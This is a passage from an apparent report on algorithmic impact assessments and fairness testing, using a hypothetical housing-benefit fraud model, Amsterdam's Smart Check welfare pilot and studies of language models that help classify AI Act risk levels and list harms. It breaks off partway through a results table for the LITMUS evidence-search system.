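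Some answers that look like descriptions are harder to sort because they have more than one meaning. "The model treats all applicants equally" could mean that the model uses the same formula for everyone, which is true but of little interest. It could also mean that honest applicants from every group are equally likely to be flagged, which only a measurement could support.

### One prediction, written twice

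The office might predict the main harm to honest applicants like this:

> Some applicants may experience delays in payment, which could lead to financial difficulty in certain cases.

No outcome could show this to be false. It would be correct if one family fell into arrears, if a thousand did, and, because of the word "may", if none did. The office could instead write:

> Among applicants whom investigators cleared in the first year, the share who owe at least a month's rent three months after applying will be at most 5 percentage points higher than among applicants who scored just below the cutoff and received their money on time. The office will survey 1,000 people in each group and publish the result within 18 months of launch.

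If the test result above holds, investigators will clear about 1,400 applicants a year, so a 5-point difference in arrears would amount to 70 households. An official who approves the model on this basis knows that the office expects the model's errors to push up to 70 households a year into arrears. The office needs the comparison because some tenants fall behind on their rent anyway. A larger survey measures the difference more precisely. If about 10% of tenants are in arrears, chance alone could shift the difference by nearly 5 points with 300 people in each group, but by less than 3 points with 1,000.

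The second version also has flaws. Nobody has investigated the people just below the cutoff, so that group includes some fraud. Families who have lost their homes are hard to reach, which would make the result look better than it is. The office could have predicted "30 percentage points" and almost certainly been right, so a reviewer has to ask why it chose 5. But a critic can argue about these points, which is hardly possible with the first version. None of the four templates expressly requires a prediction of this kind.

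### How the wording steers people

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari tested whether a template changes which harms people think of. Thirty-eight students in an AI ethics course worked in teams of three or four, and each team used one of three templates: the Canadian AIA, one from the US federal Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. The students played the parts of machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative at a firm with an imagined video chatbot. The chatbot was for general use in half of the teams and interviewed job applicants in the other half. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, which took place in a single 80-minute class.

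Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Five students with Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody with the other templates did. Several students with the US template, the only one with a question about people under 18, brought up children. Some concerns, such as job losses among people who would never use the product, were new to the whole class.

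The students' average concern about generative AI also rose, from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence for the templates because every student completed one, and an hour of discussion without a form might have had the same effect. The differences between templates are more convincing, although the groups were small and the researchers ran no significance tests. They matter for the European Commission's FRIA template because many assessments will probably leave out waiting time if the template has no question about it.

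Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the form in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*. They worked with 14 people who build AI systems and 6 compliance experts and went through five versions. The builders had trouble imagining realistic risks under the headings used in laws and standards, such as risks to "groups" or "societies". The final template therefore sorts risks by whether they come from the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society. It also has sections on the system's use, mitigation, benefits and governance.

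The researchers then filled in the template for a real app that helps people in meetings, and 8 other builders and 5 experts compared the report with a more conventional one. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and both reports as easy to use. These ratings are opinions about a document, and a report can look complete even if its predictions are wrong. One expert cited a national system for estimating people's chances in the labour market, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic, a risk nobody had foreseen.

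### When is an answer good enough?

The Dutch ministry responsible for digital government paid for the FRAIA pilots in 2023 to promote the template and collect feedback. Moderators from Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government IT team, led the sessions, which had between 3 and 20 participants. Each pilot was planned to take five hours, usually spread over two or three days. The systems assessed ranged from simple business rules to machine learning, and some were already in use.

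Straatman and colleagues report that participants who had been sceptical were always positively surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and one organisation discovered problems that it also needed to fix outside the project. This praise calls for some caution because the organisations had volunteered, Utrecht University had developed the template, and Iris Muis, who co-wrote the report, had also co-written the FRAIA. The report's criticisms are probably more reliable, since Straatman and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate them.

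Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, and the FRAIA gave no guidance on this. Some had not decided who would receive the finished document or what decision it would inform. The moderators from Rijks ICT Gilde found that discussion of many questions stayed relatively superficial, and that participants often had time to discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in general terms. The Utrecht moderators replied that deeper work was the organisation's own task and that five hours could get it started. Both views are reasonable, but a five-hour discussion will mostly produce descriptions and predictions, so somebody has to take measurements afterwards.

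The report concludes that the FRAIA is not a sufficient tool for accountability. If a team finds that an algorithm is unnecessary or harms rights disproportionately, it has reason to change or stop the project, but a favourable conclusion does not mean the project should go ahead. This is a good rule for self-assessments in general. A team that wants its project approved has no motive to invent a serious problem, so outsiders can usually believe it when it reports one.

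Staff at the streaming company had similar difficulties. Ashar and colleagues analysed 107 completed assessments and interviewed eight employees, including engineers, managers and the people who coordinated the assessments. Teams lacked measures of harm, baselines and thresholds for action. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood, and others relied on data from systems another team controlled. Many had no time or engineers to run the tests.

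Even so, the teams found specific harms. One system created compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Recommendations might be worse in countries where the company had little data. Fraud detection could wrongly block genuine customers from the music service. The benefits office's error was similar but more serious, because a tenant could lose their home. The researchers credit the assessments with improving recommendations and search and reducing unnecessary data use. However, they give no figures for harm before and after the assessments, and they did not interview the artists or listeners, so the study is better evidence about the difficulties than about the benefits.

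### People who see no risk in their own system

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; RAI stands for "responsible AI") describes a technology organisation where many people did not try to answer the templates' questions. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached staff. During about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, the researchers saw data scientists largely ignore the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was that the project had none.

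This finding comes from one organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings. It still matters to anyone who reads assessments, because an answer of "no significant impact" may come from someone who gave the question ten seconds' thought. A form completed after launch can also look identical to one that influenced the design, unless it has a reliable date and a history of changes.

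The researchers then tried to get such people to think harder. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI, and asked each to look for harms in a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's template. Everyone did the first task without help, but for the second they received short fictional stories, written by a language model, about harm from their own system. Some got ordinary stories, and others got stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example of the second type, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because few people use it, and the disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped for hours.

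On average, participants given ordinary stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second, and named 0.31 new categories of harm. Those given striking stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first task and 16.6 on the second, and named 1.38 new categories. The stories always came second, so practice may account for part of the increase, but practice would affect both groups and cannot easily explain the difference between them.

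But more categories do not make an assessment more accurate. The striking stories were somewhat less relevant to the systems than the ordinary ones, and the researchers admit that some were overly dramatic. In the benefits office, a story about a family evicted on live television could distract everyone from 1,400 households that wait six weeks for their money. Staff can use stories to find possible harms, but they then need data to judge which are likely.

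### Impacts and harms

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) make a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if everyone answered carefully. They distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which an assessment records. Harms are varied and often hard to count, but holding an organisation to account requires something people can observe and compare. People therefore agree on a measurable stand-in, which they call the impact.

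The organisation that does the assessment usually has the data and the experts and writes the document, so it usually chooses the stand-in measure for the harm. It tends to choose something it already measures, and can then manage the number without doing much about the harm. Metcalf and colleagues therefore warn that assessments can become a routine exercise that, in words Ashar and colleagues quote, "does not account for the harms algorithmic systems can engender in practice".

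In the benefits office, the obvious stand-in for impact is the average time until an honest applicant gets paid, which the payment system already records. Suppose 1,000 cleared applicants with simple cases wait 40 days and 400 with complicated cases wait 45, an average of about 41 days. The office then tells its investigators to do the simple cases first. Those now take 20 days and the complicated ones 80, and the average falls to 37. The recorded impact has improved, but the 400 applicants with complicated cases, perhaps those with the most irregular incomes, now wait nearly twice as long.

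Rent arrears are a better stand-in because they are closer to the harm itself, but they miss families that paid the rent by borrowing from relatives or buying less food. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the people who bear the harms should have a say in what counts as an impact, not that organisations should stop measuring. A questionnaire that officials complete among themselves doesn't give those people a say.

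### The case for standard questions

Letting each office write freely about its own system would not solve this problem, because the office would still have to choose a stand-in measure and could choose the one with the best result. If every benefits office has to report the share of cleared applicants in arrears after three months, none of them can switch to average waiting time in a bad year. Fixed questions also let readers compare offices, which is especially useful where several have bought the same model. Straatman and colleagues recommend better coordination between Dutch municipalities for this reason, and Bogucka and colleagues designed their template around legislation and international standards partly to allow comparisons between companies.

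The studies also suggest that people overlook much of what they aren't asked about. Several students thought of children after their template prompted them to, and the data scientist who was not asked about any particular harm saw no concerns. Many people who complete assessments want more standardisation. Staff at the streaming company asked for thresholds and scorecards, and the Dutch organisations asked for guidance on what counts as a sufficient answer.

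Students and Dutch officials both found some of the fixed questions irrelevant to their systems, and the officials wanted a shorter version. A fixed list also leaves out issues its writers did not foresee. In some FRAIA pilots, the algorithm did not affect any fundamental right, but the discussion raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible. A good moderator can make room for such objections, but a form without a suitable field probably won't capture them.

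A template could keep a small set of compulsory measures and add the same open question to each one: who could suffer serious harm without this number getting worse? The benefits office would then have to report its average waiting time and also write about the 400 households with complicated cases.

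## Tests and pilots before launch

Pre-deployment testing measures how a system performs, overall and for different groups, before anyone uses it on live cases. Nobody can check the benefits office's prediction about rent arrears until investigators start holding back payments, but the office can test the model on past cases and count how often it wrongly flags honest tenants. The model can push an honest tenant into arrears only by flagging that tenant first. US federal agencies have to do this testing for high-impact AI and, according to the National Law Review, must look for benefits as well as risks.

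### From a predicted harm to a test

The office has to choose an outcome, the groups to compare, the data, a metric and a threshold for refusing to launch. The outcome here is a flag on an application that was in order. The office needs some reason to expect a difference between the groups. Tenants with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers, send in untidy paperwork that past investigators may have found suspicious, so the office compares them with tenants on regular wages. It cannot compare tenants by ethnicity if it has never recorded it.

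Choosing test data is hard because the office knows for certain that an applicant was honest only if somebody investigated. It therefore has to test the model on people whom investigators suspected and then cleared. These people are not typical of the 50,000 who apply each year.

The office uses the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags, as its metric. It decides that it will not launch the model if the rates in the two groups differ by more than 5 percentage points. It should write this down before it sees any results, because people who have spent a year on a project will find it easy to argue that a 6-point difference is also acceptable.

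Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to make such choices, called context specification. The people who run, use or are subject to a system first say in their own words what worries them. Evaluators then turn each worry into a "construct", a defined, observable property, and write down how the system might bring it about. They also note whether a computer test would be enough or somebody has to watch people at work.

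Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use a tool it has bought to rank candidates for the job of rail operations controller. A benchmark might show that the tool ranks a standard set of CVs much as experts would, but not whether hurried staff open only the top few applications, or whether the tool overlooks the skills a controller needs when trains stop running. To learn how staff use the ranking, the operator would have to record how often they override it and whether they read the tool's summary before the application itself. This depends on the workplace, so two operators with the same tool could get very different results.

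In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) start from a one-page worksheet with entries for the use case, sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected positive and negative impacts, and performance measures. The researchers, from the US standards institute NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from the American financial sector and collected six uses, such as drafting credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. A language model expanded these into 107 test scenarios in three steps, and researchers reviewed the output of each.

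The entry for indirect users is probably the most useful for the benefits office, because it covers people who never use the system but are affected by its results. Choong and colleagues also suggest why systems that do well in the laboratory often do worse in use. Real data are often too sensitive to share, so developers train and test on simplified or cleaned-up data, and the model is then used on messier cases.

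Both papers describe how to prepare for testing. The railway example is hypothetical, and Choong and colleagues have not yet formally tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready. Neither paper shows that its method helps organisations predict harm better. The case for using these methods is that a team must identify a possible harm before it can measure it.

### A gap of five points

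Suppose the office's test data contain 1,000 applicants whom investigators cleared, 900 with regular wages and 100 with irregular incomes. The model flags 90 (10%) of those with regular wages and 15 (15%) of those with irregular incomes. Both rates are well above the 4% of all applications that the model will flag in use, because someone had already found all of these applicants suspicious.

The gap is 5 points, exactly the office's threshold. To see how much chance could have shifted it, the office calculates the standard error of the difference:

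√(0.10 × 0.90 / 900 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −2 to 12 points. The result is compatible with a model that treats both groups alike, or with one that wrongly flags tenants with irregular incomes more than twice as often. If the model had flagged 10 of the 100 instead of 15, the rates would have been equal.

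Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding another 9,000 wage earners would reduce the margin of error only from 7.3 points to 7.0. With 100 tenants in the smaller group, the office has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true gap is 5 points. For an 80% chance, it would need about 600 tenants in that group.

An official could easily misread "no statistically significant difference" in the test report as "no difference". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group with this result as unresolved, and reporting the raw gap, the interval, the size of each group and the smallest gap the test could have detected. In its simulations, its proposed method detected a built-in gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs at a group size of 5 and about 95% at 120.

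Real tests often have too few people. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness tests for clinical risk models, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap would take 8,000 to 12,000 patients per group. The median group in its benchmark had 308. The benefits office needs fewer people because its error rates and measure differ, but it would face a similar shortage if it tested, say, single mothers with irregular incomes.

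Whether the model passes depends on how the threshold is worded. If the office blocks the launch only if a gap is statistically significant, the model passes. It would have passed even more easily with 50 people in the smaller group, so this rule rewards offices for testing on few people. If the office instead requires the whole interval to lie below 5 points, the model fails, and the office has a reason to look for more cases. The second rule is better when a wrong flag can lead to a family losing its home.

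Pass-or-fail verdicts from fairness tests are more robust when their interval excludes the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness tests after changing only the numerical settings under which a model ran, such as the precision of its arithmetic. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point threshold, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

But the strict rule could block a system forever because of a tiny group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap looks. In such cases, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests using other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how they relate to group membership. If the fraud model adds risk for every extra source of income, the office can see the problem without a larger sample.

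### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model much like the one in the example, and tested it more thoroughly than most public bodies do. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports also published its methodology, and the city has given its own account.

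When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

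For Smart Check, the city used a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual factors. The model had 15 of these, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, lists a DPIA and a FRAIA among the completed assessments. It also describes training staff not to trust the model too much and having three different employees carry out checks before any decision. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their representatives called for an end to the experiment. The city removed some variables and continued.

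Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. To judge the results, the city had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
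|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse by that measure and 70% worse by the fourth, the false positive rate, while Dutch applicants fared worse by the second. A model that makes mistakes can't equalise all four measures if the groups differ in the share of applications that have real problems. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 in every 100 applicants in both groups, but one group has 80 honest applicants per 100 and the other has 50. An honest applicant's risk of being flagged is then 12.5% in the first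 group and 20% in the second.

In the first results, from May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

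The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. In a new test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had grown.

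In 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real inquiry into the applicant. According to the investigation, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

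The city's account is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about the pilot's design. The joint article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so that the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, neither side has firm evidence on whether the model outperformed the caseworkers.

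The two accounts of bias may be closer than they seem. The methodology gives the 22% without a confidence interval. If, for illustration, half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. Women could then have done worse in the pilot by chance, so it would be fair, though not reassuring, to call the result "inconclusive".

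The model flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score at which it flagged an application. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the reversal of the bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating. He would have liked another 12 months of testing. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

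Critics of the model saw the decision as overdue. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, no better off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to a process its own analysis had found biased. Both have a point. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's condition was to prevent unwanted discrimination "with certainty", which no pilot of 1,600 applications could have met. The caseworkers were not held to this condition and would have failed it too. A better condition would have set a maximum gap in advance and compared the model with caseworkers on the same live applications.

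Even so, the pilot exposed problems that two rounds of testing on earlier applications had missed, and the city stopped using the model before it had screened tens of thousands of people.

### What a pilot adds and what it misses

A silent trial, or shadow deployment, comes between a test on past data and a live pilot. The model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff do not see or use the scores. *STEP* (2026), a paper on medical image analysis, cites a review that found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries. A silent trial can reveal, for instance, that bank records reach the benefits office a week after the application, so the model has to score many cases with half the information missing. A test on past data would miss this problem because the records would all be there.

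Testing a model before the outcomes are known prevents a common error, letting information from after the decision slip into the test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for directing rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. In September 2022, the developers had the model list 100 people and then waited. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, about the rate the developers had expected, and the existing system would have missed 17 people whom the model would have selected for assistance. The developers still planned a randomised trial, because a correct prediction does not show that the assistance works.

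The same limit applies to the fraud model. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), silent running can test technical suitability, but measuring benefits and unnecessary reviews requires a separate comparison. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Without such a comparison, an office may credit the model with an improvement that came from hiring better investigators.

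Only a live pilot shows what investigators do with a flag and how long families then wait. But a pilot has real consequences for the people in it, so OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a US federal pilot as a system that an agency has deployed in a limited capacity. The benefits office could reduce the harm by paying rent during every investigation in the pilot. That seems reasonable, even though the office would then learn nothing about arrears.

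A pilot will probably miss rare harms. If the office pilots the model on 1,600 applications and no family loses its home, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,600, by the usual rule of thumb for a 95% upper limit. At 50,000 applications a year, that would be up to 94 families a year.

A pilot also provides evidence only about the system and place it tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions of language models while organisations change their prompts and documents, so one round of testing soon goes out of date. A change in housing benefit rules could similarly make tests of the fraud model out of date. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns against transferring a threshold from one hospital to another, and a benefits office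 should be equally cautious about adopting a cutoff that worked in a neighbouring town.

The way staff use a system can also change after the pilot. During a pilot, investigators are newly trained and know that somebody is watching. Two years later, with a backlog, they may accept every flag or ignore most of them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* suggests using alert times and override records to check for this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a dangerous reaction to infection. An office can run a similar check only if it has set up such records before launch.

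### Testing a model the office cannot inspect

The software company may refuse to show the office its code or training data, but the office can still test the model's inputs and outputs. It can submit the 1,000 cleared applications, collect the scores and calculate the error rates itself. It can also submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the number of employers. The test is fair only if the company didn't train the model on the same cases. That is a real danger here because the company built the model from the office's own past investigations, so the office should hold back some cases from the start.

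When privacy law or trade secrets prevent an organization from sharing data, outside testers can send it their code to run instead. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their code to Amsterdam officials, who ran it on the real welfare data and returned only totals. A benefits office could make the same arrangement with a supplier. However, the outsiders have to trust the numbers they receive. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including how it had split its data for training and testing.

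*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where providers try out systems under official supervision before selling them. Every member state must have one by August 2027. The team's software can run tests entirely on the provider's premises and is designed to keep a log that reveals later tampering. The team has tried only parts of it in a real sandbox so far. Participation is voluntary, so the office can ask whether its supplier has taken part but can't assume it has.

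The supplier's records are another source of evidence. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must document its testing procedures and performance metrics. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for this documentation that treat each version as a fixed record. The purchase contract should give the office access to the test results and advance notice of every new version, because otherwise the office could spend months testing one version and then launch another.

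## Language models that draft or judge assessments

By this point the benefits office has a description of its fraud model, test results and perhaps a report on a pilot, and someone has to turn these into forty pages of answers. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write a first draft in minutes, and the EU's template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is due to come with an automated tool. Language models can do four jobs in an assessment, and some of the results are much easier to check than others.

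| Task | What the benefits office might ask | What a person could check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the use | Is our fraud model high-risk under the AI Act? | The law, although lawyers may disagree |
| Listing possible harms | Whom could the model hurt, and how? | Past incidents, which cover only some harms |
| Drafting answers | How will investigators use the score? | The office's own staff and records |
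| Judging documents | Does the supplier's documentation meet the rule on human oversight? | The opinions of legal experts |

Researchers can score hundreds of classifications or verdicts at once, but drafting is harder to study because investigators work differently from one office to the next, so no single answer about how they work is right for every office.

### From a description to a draft

Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, present IBM's catalogue of AI risks and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source programs that work with it. Each entry in the catalogue explains a risk and why it matters, with a public example where one exists and links to similar entries in other organisations' lists. An office would use the tools roughly like this:

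1. Staff describe the planned use in a few sentences.
2. A language model compares the description with the catalogue and picks out the risks that seem most relevant.
3. The model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire, which can be the organisation's own.
4. The software looks up measures linked to those risks. Some are "detectors", programs that screen for problems such as biased text while the system runs. Others are actions that NIST recommends.
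5. A person checks the result and signs it.

Bagehorn and colleagues expect software to do much of this work, with "human feedback and sign-off provided only when necessary". They also call manual verification essential for compliance and auditing. However, they give no rule for deciding when a check is necessary, and they don't test whether the drafts are accurate.

Much depends on the description in the first step. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that the same weakness in a model can be trivial in one use and serious in another. A false sentence in a film review summary does little damage, but one in a contract summary could be expensive. They therefore want a description to cover the specific problem the system will solve, who works with it, who uses its output and where that output ends up. They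 add that this knowledge is usually spread among people who join and leave a project at different stages.

Suppose the benefits office enters: "A machine learning model ranks housing support applications by risk of fraud, and trained investigators review the highest-ranked cases." A language model could write several good pages on bias, privacy and explanations from this accurate description. But the description doesn't mention that the office stops payments during an investigation. If staff add that families typically wait six weeks for their money, rent arrears become an obvious topic. Without that detail, the language model would have to guess, and a reader of the polished draft might not notice the gap.

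### Classifying the use

*Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how to guide practitioners through the AI Act's risk levels, calls applying the rules "far from straightforward", even though the Act's list of high-risk uses makes classification look like the easiest task to automate.

For *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues had a language model invent 339 AI systems, each meant to fit one of four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited risk or minimal risk. A smaller model then looked up relevant articles of the AI Act and assigned a level to each system. The researchers scored its answers using F1, which combines precision and recall. For the high-risk level, precision is the share of systems labelled high-risk that are high-risk, and recall is the share of high-risk systems that the model labelled as such.

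F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited risk and 0.45 for minimal risk. The minimal-risk score is low mainly because the model recognised only 29% of those systems and put the rest in a higher level. It also put about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems in another level, which is more worrying because an office might skip its FRIA if the model rates its system too low.

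These figures depend on a doubtful answer key. The researchers asked the first model to write an example for each risk level, then treated that level as the correct answer. They acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the data. They also define limited risk partly by Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems under the Act.

Newer models do well on questions about the Act. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 open-ended questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an older search-based model and five specialist assistants. Experts had written up to five criteria for each answer, and another language model checked whether the answers met them. A person reviewed 50 of these checks and agreed with all of them. GPT-5.5 with web search met every criterion on 89% of the questions. The two best specialist assistants scored 89% and 90%,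 so they ranked higher overall mostly because their answers were shorter and their references better chosen. When a simulated user objected that the answer might contain invented facts, GPT-5.5's score with web search fell to 85%.

One of the most common "errors" came from a question about whether a system that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, in one of the Act's listed areas, counts as high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", and the checker gave a fail in 43 of 48 judgements, typically because the answer was "not necessarily". That looks like the better answer, because the exceptions in Article 6(3) never apply to systems that profile people. The fraud model profiles applicants, so a flat "no" based on one of these exceptions would be wrong. Virgolin and colleagues accept that failures of this kind may partly reflect the preference of whoever wrote the criteria.

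The benchmark is also based on the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before that summer's amendment. An assistant could therefore get full marks for a start date that is now 16 months too early. An office that uses such a tool should ask which version of the law the tool relies on and have a lawyer confirm any answer that would release the office from a duty.

### Listing possible harms

Nobody has a complete list of the harms an AI system could cause, so researchers need another source to compare a model's list with. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) used 91,930 news articles on AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, 17,590 of which mentioned negative impacts. They compared general-purpose chat models, including GPT-4, with models they had fine-tuned on harms from these articles. A small fine-tuned model described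 harms about as well as GPT-4 did. The chat models missed some categories of harm that the fine-tuned models produced.

These models are all old now, and the researchers asked for only one negative impact of each technology. The gaps therefore show which harms a model lists first, not what it would list if asked for fifty. They still matter to an office that stops at the first answer. News coverage also has gaps, and a wrongful arrest probably gets more attention than a six-week delay in housing support.

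Another way to widen the list is to ask about one group of people at a time. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used Risk Atlas Nexus to assess three systems from the viewpoints of different simulated people, such as patients, surgeons and fraud analysts. One system blocked customers' transactions on suspicion of fraud, which is fairly close to what the benefits office plans. The assessments of that system listed 30 risks across eight roles, and at least two roles differed on 20 of them. For a medical diagnosis assistant, roles differed on 10 of 47 risks.

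The researchers reworded each description in six ways so that the results would not depend on phrasing. They kept a risk for a given role only if it appeared for every rewording that produced any risks, which eliminated most of them. A single run of such a tool is therefore a poor guide to which risks exist. The strict rule may also have created some of the disagreement, because a risk that appeared every time for patients and all but once for surgeons counted as a conflict. An office that is still looking for harms would do better to keep every risk that appears even once and let people cross out those that do not apply, bearing in mind that a simulated tenant is a language model's guess about tenants.

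Models may be more useful for prompting people to think than for replacing them, as the striking stories in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues illustrate.

### How LITMUS looks for evidence

A list of harms is more useful if it comes with reasons to believe them. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, a November paper from IBM Research, describe a system that searches for published evidence linking a particular risk to a particular use. It takes the risks from a list of 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the paper's main example, the use is voice commands in cars and the risk is unfair discrimination:

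1. The software joins the two into one claim, that unfair discrimination is a risk in voice-command systems for vehicles.
2. A language model splits this into smaller claims about parts of the use. One concerns the voice-command function as a whole and another its processing of natural language.
3. The software searches the web for each smaller claim and collects short passages.
4. It estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and combines these estimates into a probability that the claim is true.
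5. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS marks the risk as supported and lists the sources on a "risk card".

Each pairing of a use with a risk takes two to three minutes on a laptop, so an office could go through all 24 types in about an hour.

For the test, the researchers took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures and harms involving AI. A language model rewrote each incident as a planned use, leaving out what had gone wrong. No database records risks that do not apply, so the researchers had ChatGPT write 120 more cases in which the risk was meant to be irrelevant, such as environmental harm from an offline spell-checker. They gave every case to LITMUS and to an ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-120B, once with the claim that the risk applied and once with the claim that it did not.

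| Wording of the claim | System | Real risks found, of 200 | Real risks missed | False alarms, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 4 | 33 |
| "This is a risk" | Plain model | 199 | 1 | 32 |
| "This is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 23 | 11 |
| "This is not a risk" | Plain model | 200 | 0 | 55 |

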